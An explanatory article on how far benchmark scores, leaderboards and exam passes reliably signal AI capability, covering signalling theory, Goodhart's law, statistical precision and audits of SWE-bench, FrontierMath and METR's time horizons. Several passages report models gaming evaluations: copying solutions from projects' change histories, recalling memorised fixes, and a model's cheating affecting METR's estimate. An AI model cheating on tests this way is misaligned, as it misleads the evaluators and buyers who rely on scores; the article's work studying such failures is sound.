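# Whether credentials and test results reliably signal what AI systems can do

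## What is a capability signal, and what makes one informative?

A capability signal is any observable evidence offered for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A capability is what the system can do when someone competent has set it up and it tries. Performance on any one test may overstate or understate that capability. Buyers, regulators and the public rarely have the means to examine a system themselves, so they rely on test scores, rankings, exam passes, certificates and the reputation of whoever makes the claim.

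The most familiar signal is the test score a developer reports for its own model on release. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies of AI testing and found that such scores are central to how companies market new models to customers and investors. An outside organisation may also run the test, which matters most to readers who have reason to doubt the developer. Leaderboards rank models against each other. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena's influence on the media, the AI industry and academia as enormous.

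Developers also give their models exams written for people, such as the bar exam, because a lay reader already has some idea of what a pass means. Purchasing departments may ask for a certificate, which is a certifier's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. That standard may have little to do with what the product can do. Nearly everyone relies on the reputation of the developer or evaluator when checking would take too long. Governments have begun to rely on scores as well. Eriksson and colleagues expect test results to help determine, under the European Union's AI Act, whether a high-risk system is accurate enough and which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

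### The basic terms

Suppose a company wants software that finds errors in invoices. It collects 100 invoices, plants an error in 50 of them, and counts how many of the 100 a system sorts correctly. This test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Each invoice is an item. The harness is the software around the model during the test, which supplies the instructions, tools, memory and a budget of time or money. A model that gets a calculator and a second look at each invoice may do much better than the same model without them, so a score always describes a model together with a harness.

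Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. A test looks reliable if a system scores 81 on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, but not if it scores 64 on Tuesday. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a sudoku race, which gives every player an exact time but is a poor way to find out who is more intelligent.

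A test can be reliable without being valid. If all 50 faulty invoices happen to come from one supplier, a system can score 100 every time by recognising the supplier's letterhead. Eriksson and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. A third property, predictive validity, is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. The company could assess this by checking whether systems with higher scores go on to find more errors in its accounts department.

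Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put these ideas into one equation:

score = quality + bias + noise / B

Quality is what people want to know but cannot observe. Bias is any predictable gap between quality and score, such as the one the letterhead produces. Noise is chance variation, and B is how well the benchmark's items tell systems apart. Halving B doubles the noise term, which quadruples its variance. Esposito and Zhang call B "benchmark validity", although in the equation it affects only precision, not bias. If a system relies on the letterhead, adding more items of the same sort would give it a very precise score for an ability it lacks.

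### How far a signal should move a belief

A signal informs to the extent that capable systems produce it more often than incapable ones do. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(signal | capable) / P(signal | not capable)

The prior odds are the odds that the system is capable before anyone sees the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If 90% of capable systems and 10% of incapable systems pass a test, the ratio is 9. A pass then moves a system with even prior odds, 1 to 1, to 9 to 1, which is a 90% probability that it is capable. Developers can game the test by raising their scores without a matching rise in capability. If 60% of incapable systems then pass, and capable systems pass at the same rate as before, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. This drop comes entirely from the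 higher pass rate among incapable systems, whose results readers seldom see.

| Test | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass, prior odds even | Confidence after a pass, prior odds 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| Gamed | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| Too easy | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 10% |
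| Strict | 40% | 1% | 40 | 98% | 82% |

The figures are invented, but they show how much the starting point matters. Someone who thought a claim unlikely, with odds of 1 to 9, should be no more than undecided after a pass on the sound test. A pass on the strict test is nearly conclusive, but a failure only lowers confidence from 50% to 38%, because most capable systems fail it too.

The row for the easy test describes saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item discriminates best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the strongest current systems. Much easier items don't separate these systems because all of them succeed, and much harder items don't because all of them fail. Items become even less informative when developers or their models have seen them. A benchmark can therefore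 lose its value even though its items, scoring rule and arithmetic are all still correct.

Applying the rule requires distinguishing a system passing a test from its developer publishing a pass. Suppose an incapable model has a 10% chance of passing on any one attempt, and its developer privately tries ten versions and publishes the best result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer of a capable model who does the same is almost certain to get a pass. A reader who began at even odds should therefore end up about 61% confident that the model is capable, hardly more than with the gamed test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of providers test many variants privately and release only the best performer.

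Several signals together can be much stronger than one if their errors are independent. Two independent passes on sound tests give a combined likelihood ratio of 81, which raises even odds to about 99% confidence. If the same trick lets an incapable model pass both tests, the second pass adds no evidence.

### Why cost matters: Spence's model

The likelihoods in Bayes' rule depend partly on what people choose to do. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the standard account of that choice in economics. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so the employer has to judge by visible attributes. Spence uses the term "indices" for attributes outside the applicant's control, such as age, and "signals" for those the applicant can change at a cost. His main example of a signal is education.

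Spence supposes that an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker is worth 2. Getting y units of education costs an unproductive worker y and a productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so a worker who gets no education nets 1. An unproductive worker who gets y* units nets 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A productive worker who does the same nets 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the productive workers get the education, even though in this example it doesn't make anyone more productive.

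The same reasoning applies to a developer who wants to convince buyers that a model is capable. Suppose a benchmark result brings in 10 units of extra profit, and reaching it costs 4 with a capable model and 12 with an incapable one. The developer of the capable model gains 6, while the developer of the incapable model would lose 2 and so doesn't try. A buyer can therefore trust the result. Then someone finds a cheap way to tune weak models to the test, cutting the cost from 12 to 6. The developer of the incapable model now gains 4 by publishing the result, so both developers publish. A buyer who gave a model even odds of being capable before seeing the result still does afterward. Economists call the first situation a separating equilibrium and the second a pooling equilibrium.

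After the change, reaching the result still costs less with a capable model (4) than without one (6), but that difference alone does not make the result informative. Faking the result must also cost more than the reward for it. Spence makes a similar point with an example in which workers can get only one or three units of education. One unit is too little to set productive workers apart, and three cost them more than they gain, so no informative threshold exists. A pass-or-fail test can be uninformative for the same reason if its only pass mark is trivial or out of reach.

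The reward of 10 would shrink once buyers realised that some developers were faking the result. Suppose that half of all models are capable and that the reward is proportional to buyers' confidence that a model with the result is capable. If every developer published the result, confidence would be 50% and the reward would be 5, less than the 6 it costs to fake, so some developers of incapable models would stop publishing. The market reaches equilibrium when two-thirds of the developers of incapable models publish, because confidence is then 60% and the reward of 6 equals the cost of faking. The result is now a weaker signal, but it remains informative unless the cost of faking falls to 5. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyses this middle state, called partial pooling, in a model where AI assistance lowers the cost of imitating good work. It concludes that conditions which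 rule out full pooling do not necessarily restore full separation.

The job market offers evidence that this mechanism operates outside theoretical models, because AI has made one signal about workers much easier to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform for short contracts. Before large language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job, so employers had good reason to value them. After language models made tailoring nearly effortless, employers would pay much less for it, and it stopped predicting completion.

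Galdin and Silbert also simulated the older market without written signals. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on their fitted model and on the assumption that the signal vanishes entirely, so the before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence.

The seller of a weak product can sometimes send a good signal honestly. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market for lemons, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Some of the low-quality AI systems in the simulation have high accuracy but fall short on another dimension of quality. Their sellers have every incentive to publish the true accuracy figure. In Spence's terms, the cost of the signal is low for these sellers because it depends only on accuracy, while buyers also care about the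 other dimension. Spence also noticed that an attribute may work as a signal for some kinds of job and not for others.

His model even allows a requirement that everyone meets and employers learn nothing from. If employers treat the absence of a degree as proof of low ability, and the degree is easy enough to get, all applicants get one because they would be paid less without it. Employers then pay them all the average wage. They never find out whether their belief is wrong, because they never meet an applicant without the degree. Buyers who refuse to consider any system without a particular certificate are in much the same position, because they will not find out whether uncertified systems are worse.

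Reputation also affects whether faking a result pays. Spence deliberately left it out because he was writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signalling. AI developers and evaluators make new claims every few months. The developer in the earlier example could fake a result for 6 and gain 10. If there is also a one-in-two chance that somebody exposes the fake and the firm loses 10 in later business, the expected cost rises to 11 and faking no longer pays. This deterrent works only if somebody checks claims and buyers remember the outcome. It is also weaker for a firm that needs one spectacular result to survive the year, since that firm will care less about later business than the example assumes.

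### Goodhart's law

Spence focused mostly on stable states, in which the employer's beliefs and the applicants' choices keep confirming each other. Goodhart's law describes the transition from one state to another. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

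The law describes how a benchmark becomes less informative as people come to rely on it. When a test is new, developers gain nothing from a high score and have not prepared for it, so its scores track ability fairly well. People notice this and start using the scores to decide what to buy, invest in and put in headlines. Developers then have a reason to raise the scores directly, by training on material that contains the test's items, reporting selectively, or tuning a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. The pass rate among incapable systems rises from 10% towards 60%, but readers still trust a pass as much as they did when the rate was 10%.

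How long they remain wrong depends on feedback. In Spence's model, an employer sees how the people he hires turn out and revises his beliefs before the next round of hiring. A company that installs an AI system and records the system's mistakes can do the same. An investor or journalist who only reads scores gets no such feedback, and may not notice for years that a score is no longer informative.

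Goodhart's law has exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the true goal as the sum of a proxy measure and a discrepancy. In one of the cases it defines, the proxy stays informative however high someone pushes it, and the goal rises to its maximum. In the worst case, pushing the proxy higher eventually drives the goal to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces the difference to how often extreme discrepancies occur. When they are common compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest scores increasingly belong to cases where the measure is badly wrong, so selecting on the score becomes useless and eventually harmful. This gives some reason to be warier of a record score than of a middling one, at least on a test that people have tried hard to beat.

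Test organisers can also change the incentives. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model a leaderboard as a game in which each developer knows its own model's ability, can raise its score by training for the benchmark, and receives a reward that depends on rank. They prove that current benchmarks generally give this game no stable outcome. A small gain can swap two neighbours on the list, so some developer always has a reason to change how much it trains for the benchmark. They also examine tune-before-test, a protocol in which the organiser gives every model the same additional training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Such training has diminishing returns, so once every model has had enough of it, a developer can gain very little by adding more.

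In Chen and colleagues' case study of one benchmark, the organiser trained the models for 3,000 steps, after which a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. Under what they call mild conditions, the only stable outcome is that developers invest nothing extra and the ranking follows true ability. In Spence's terms, faking the signal once again costs more than it earns. The scheme requires developers to let an outsider train their models, and those who keep their models private may well refuse.

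### "Which system is better?" and "can this system do X?"

Even an accurate score may be enough for one decision but not another. It may show a buyer which of three products is best without showing a hospital whether any of them is good enough to read scans unsupervised, because the best of the three may still be unfit for the job.

Esposito and Zhang's equation shows why the two questions call for different evidence. Subtracting one system's score from another's cancels any bias they share. If two systems with true scores of 70 and 60 both gain 15 points from leaked test items, they score 85 and 75, so their order is right but both scores are too high. If only the weaker system gains the 15 points, it scores 75 against the stronger system's 70, and the order is wrong too. Rankings can therefore easily be wrong when developers differ in how hard they prepare for the test.

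*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines what researchers may infer from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the main test in image recognition. Error rates on ImageNet do not carry over reliably to other collections, because they are very sensitive to where the images come from. Rankings carry over much better, so models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well elsewhere. *SHELF* (2026) finds something similar in a narrow area of language technology. It ranks 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting, on an artificial library catalogue and on two collections of real records. The rankings agreed well enough to pass a threshold set before most of the comparisons were run.

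We can't safely assume the same of the language models behind today's chatbots. Chen and colleagues note that older benchmarks such as ImageNet came with a common training set, so everyone trained on the same data. Language-model benchmarks usually supply only the test and leave the training to each developer. Rankings of these models can vary substantially from one benchmark to the next, even among benchmarks meant to measure similar abilities.

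A first-place ranking also depends on which other models are ranked. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models developers who care about coming first within a category, such as models whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may enter a model that has no chance of leading the overall ranking, because it can still lead its category. That result helps a buyer who needs that kind of model compare the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether the winner can do the buyer's work.

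If every system on the market passes a demanding and well-guarded test of invoice checking, the passes are good evidence that each system can check invoices, but they don't help anyone choose between them.

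## How precise is a benchmark score?

Every benchmark score depends partly on chance, because a benchmark holds only a small sample of the tasks that somebody could have written for it. Another sample of the same kind and difficulty would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, which for a pass rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

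Here p is the share of items a system gets right and n is the number of items. An item that scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and taking the square root converts the result back into the units of the score.

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7.6 percentage points on a test of 43 items and about 2.2 on a test of 500. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which is the rate the system would reach on an unlimited supply of similar items. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true rate from 35% to 65% on the short test, and from 46% to 54% on the long one. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

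Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* bases its scores on the other 41. For the previous version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19% ±6% on 48 Tier 4 problems and 38% ±3% on 290 easier ones. The standard error formula gives 5.7 and 2.9 points, so each printed margin is a single standard error. The 95% range for the Tier 4 score is therefore about 8% to 30%, wider than the 13% to 25% a reader might infer from "±6%".

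The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 43 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true pass rate of 93% would solve all 43 about 4% of the time.

### Repeated runs and related items

Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on long tasks, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent built on GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about another third and always failed on the rest.

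Running a test again removes only part of the error. Suppose a 43-item test has the same mix, and the model passes the variable items half the time. Its expected score is 50%. Luck within the run contributes a standard error of 4.4 points and the choice of items contributes 6.2, for a total of 7.6, because the squares add. With six runs per item, which is METR's practice, the first part shrinks to 1.8 points and the total to 6.5. More runs can't reduce the total below 6.2, because that part of the error comes from having only 43 items.

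Chance variation within a single run can put the wrong model first. If twenty equally able models of this kind were each tested once, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average, even if every result were reported.

Technical faults add to the variation. Epoch AI counted three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts at the old Tier 4 as wrong because they never finished, even after at least ten retries each. The model scored 19%, or nine correct answers, and three more would have raised its score to 25%. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4, eight of the 48 attempts ran into connection errors, and the model scored 2%, or one correct answer. Changing the harness, the software that runs the model on the test, can also change a score.

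The formula also assumes that items are independent. Items from a common source often aren't, since a model that does well on one item from a software project will tend to do well on the others. When items come in equal groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose 500 programming problems are spread evenly over 12 projects, or about 42 per project. With an r of only 0.05 (an invented figure), the variance triples. The 500 items then give about as much information as 165 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.9 points. The larger standard error is the relevant one for predicting how the model will do on other projects.

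### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose one model solves 375 of 500 items (75%) and another solves 360 (72%). Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the scores came from separate tests, the difference between them would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Both models took the same test, however, which allows a more precise comparison. Items that both models pass or both fail provide no evidence about which is better. If, of n items, the first model alone solves b and the second alone solves c, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. With b = 25 and c = 10 this comes to 1.2 points, so a gap of 3 is fairly good evidence that the first model is better. With b = 85 and c = 70 it comes to 2.5 points, so the same gap is only weak evidence. The published percentages are the same in both cases,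 so a reader needs the item-by-item results to tell them apart, and announcements rarely include those.

Sometimes the totals alone show that a lead is too small to establish which model is better. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a clear lead on Tier 4, at 87.8% ±5.2 against 78.0% ±6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36 and 32 correct answers. Fable 5 may well be better, but a four-problem lead doesn't establish it. The strongest case for Fable 5 is that it solved every problem GPT-5.5 Pro solved and four more. If two equally good models differed on only four problems, one model would solve all four one time in eight. If they differed on 14 problems, the most these totals allow, a split at least as lopsided as 9–5 would occur about 42% of the time.

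### Items that reject correct answers

The standard error is calculated as if every item were scored correctly, but some items have a wrong answer in the answer key, an ambiguous question, or an automatic test that rejects correct answers.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the code to fix or add it. The change must pass tests the model cannot see, most of which the project's programmers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI found many of the original problems faulty, so in 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every major release.

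In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even with a correct solution.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics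 library, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. On that assumption, correct solutions could have raised the best score by less than 3 points, although progress seemed to have slowed with 19 points still to gain.

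The 59.4% of problems that OpenAI found to be broken is a share of those it audited, not of all of SWE-bench Verified, and it deliberately audited problems that o3 often failed. That choice also made the audit unlikely to find tests that accept bad code, because o3 would pass such tests every time and the problems would never come up for review.

A system can score above such a ceiling only by passing items that correct work alone would not pass. It might guess an unstated requirement, remember the original solution, or exploit a weakness in the test. A score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified would require passing 450 problems, including at least 32 of the faulty ones, so readers should be more suspicious of it.

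Scores below the ceiling can include the same kind of pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly request. The model's written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem text in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions in front of it and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but how many points this added to their scores is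 unknown.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group examined the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share may be higher.

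This audit could also find lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass. The agents named lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Most of the other broken tasks have tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require.

If a correct solution fails every broken task except those with lenient tests, the highest legitimate score is 76.7% by the agents' count and 75.3% by the engineers'. The best models had already scored 80.3%, so on that assumption they passed at least 26 tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second, that a correct solution would fail.

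That inference is weaker than it looks for two reasons. A broken task may be unfair rather than impossible, so a model can sometimes guess what the tests require. The size of the ceiling is also in dispute. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates from a separate audit of the whole set that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable, which puts the ceiling between 76% and 85%, a range that includes the score of 80.3%. Still, there is direct evidence that some passes were undeserved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' own change histories.

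### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, whose development OpenAI funded, had a different source of error. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, and very few people can check the answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share was 42% after human review. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its list of changes.

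Earlier repairs show how such errors affect scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. Five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it, and each gained about 2 points from the repair. Epoch also found a mistake in the wording of a public problem. Several models had solved it correctly as worded but received no credit.

After the June correction, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Simple arithmetic predicts this pattern. Suppose a system does correct work on a share C of items, the scoring rejects correct work at a rate r and accepts wrong work at a rate a. Then

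score = C(1 − r) + (1 − C)a

On FrontierMath, a is close to zero because the answers are typically large numbers or complicated objects that are very hard to match by luck. With r at 40%, models whose true scores are 80% and 70% score 48% and 42%. Their order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Correcting the items raises both scores and widens the gap again.

The correction's effect on any one model's score is less certain. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems. Those scores correspond to 17 of 48 problems and about 29 or 30 of 41. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the model would have had to solve nearly all of them to account for the gain, but it had solved only about 60% of the problems that were sound from the start. Some of the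 increase probably came from different settings or a luckier run.

Few benchmarks get a review this thorough. A less laborious way to look for defects is to search for items on which weaker models outperform stronger ones. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers to every item from each of six models, and repeated this with three different groups of models. They flagged between 48% and 58% of the items in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and between 4% and 8% in MATH, a set of competition problems. Their method allows up to about 5% false alarms, so chance could explain most of the flags in MATH but not those in GPQA. A flag is only a reason to examine an item. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share flagged ranged from 4% to 28%, depending on which models were tested.

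### Saturation and METR's time horizon

A defective benchmark saturates before any model reaches 100%, as SWE-bench Verified did. Even a flawless benchmark is worse at distinguishing models when their scores are near 100%. Suppose two models fail 40% and 20% of a test's 100 items. The gap is about three standard errors, so the second model is almost certainly better. If they fail 4% and 2%, the second model still makes half as many errors, but the gap is only two items, which is less than one standard error.

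METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum because it measures task difficulty in hours. A model's horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself usually finishes much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of o3, then one of the best models, at about 110 minutes.

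METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls with the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve has the form

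P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how fast success falls off. When t equals h the chance is exactly 50%. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 (again invented), the model would complete about 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour ones.

METR can estimate h precisely only if the model fails enough of the long tasks, and the best models now pass many of them. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks.

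This is because only 5 of the set's 228 tasks took a human 16 hours or longer. A pass rate on all 228 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points. On those five tasks, the standard error is about 19 points, even with six runs of each, if results vary as they did in the GPT-5 example. With a β of 0.6, success falls by about 10 points each time task length doubles, so an error of 19 points moves the estimated horizon by nearly two doublings, or almost a factor of four. METR's actual estimates vary less than this because the curve is also fitted to shorter tasks, but those help only if the curve has the right shape.

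The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the best models, so the uncertainty about this one model equals about 11 months of progress.

METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026). Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). Five hard tasks can show whether a model is able to do a particular thing, but a pass rate on so few would mean very little.

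METR published its next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. This should improve coverage, but timing people on longer tasks costs more, and experts' estimates may have to replace actual timings. Open-ended tasks also need human judges, who may disagree about the same work. In one of the new tasks, for example, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations that models had designed.

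### Which comparisons survive

Imprecision matters least for large gains on an unchanged benchmark. The top score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The standard error on 731 items is at most 1.9 points, so chance cannot explain a 57-point rise. Even if the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, and models went from failing all of them to passing all of them, about 23 points of the rise would have come from sound tasks. Memorised or copied solutions could also account for some of those 23 points.

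Smaller gains can be statistically significant without showing that models have become more capable. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not luck. But it amounts to 30 problems, and GPT-5.2 alone solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A gain of that size could come entirely from models having memorized what the hidden tests require.

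Rankings of models with widely separated scores are also still valid if the defects affect every model about equally, as they seem to have done on FrontierMath. Ranking models with close scores requires item-by-item results, and with 41 problems even those may not be enough.

Absolute claims are less reliable. Before June 2026, a claim that a model solved 35% of the hardest problems partly reflected errors in Epoch's answer sheet. Comparing a score on the old version with one on the new mixes the model's progress with the effect of the corrections. A purchasing rule or safety threshold that requires, say, 85% on SWE-bench Verified is also unreliable. By the February audit's count, a system would have to pass at least seven faulty problems to meet it, so the rule would favour models that had memorised the answers.

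Ratios between time horizons are more robust than the hours. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it pays know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. If the true times were all half as long, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. Long-term growth is also much clearer than recent growth. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, is above the 3 hours that Lee gives for GPT-5, which came out six months earlier. Lee puts Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and GPT-5.2, which came out two months before it, at 6 hours, but 6 hours is within Opus 4.6's interval.

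## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

A reasoning benchmark can give precise, correctly marked scores and still measure something other than reasoning. Its makers chose the name, and nobody can observe reasoning directly to check the scores against it. Psychologists have long had the same problem measuring intelligence and personality, and researchers now apply three of the psychologists' checks to AI benchmarks.

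Content validity is how well a benchmark's items cover the whole ability. Reasoning includes drawing conclusions from premises, tracking changing facts and noticing contradictions in a story, so a benchmark of only science questions leaves most of it out. Convergent validity is how closely the results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ARC, a set of science questions, and FlawedFictions, a test of finding inconsistencies in stories. If both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly. Discriminant validity is how far the results differ from those of tests of other abilities. If a reasoning benchmark ranks models just as a trivia quiz does, the ranking is no evidence that it measures reasoning rather than knowledge.

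Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one benchmark and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on the other, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

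Diddee and colleagues built a search tool that covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. When they searched for items about writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant. The share was 10% for the programming language Go, so a good "coding" score may mostly reflect skill in Python. They also found items on the same subject that ranked models very differently. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked close to last at completing passages about it. The comparison included only eight models, so small differences in score could have moved a model several places.

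### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

Much of the current debate goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), in which Raji, Bender and colleagues objected that the field treated a handful of influential benchmarks as measures of general progress. Researchers took a record score on ImageNet, or on a set of language tasks called GLUE, as a step towards flexible, general AI. The title alludes to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. A benchmark for general ability is also presented as complete, but it contains only the tasks its makers happened to choose.

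*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers justify the names they give their benchmarks. The study started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They answered 21 questions about each article, covering the definition of the ability, the choice of tasks, the scoring of answers and the support for its claims. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study's percentages are approximate.

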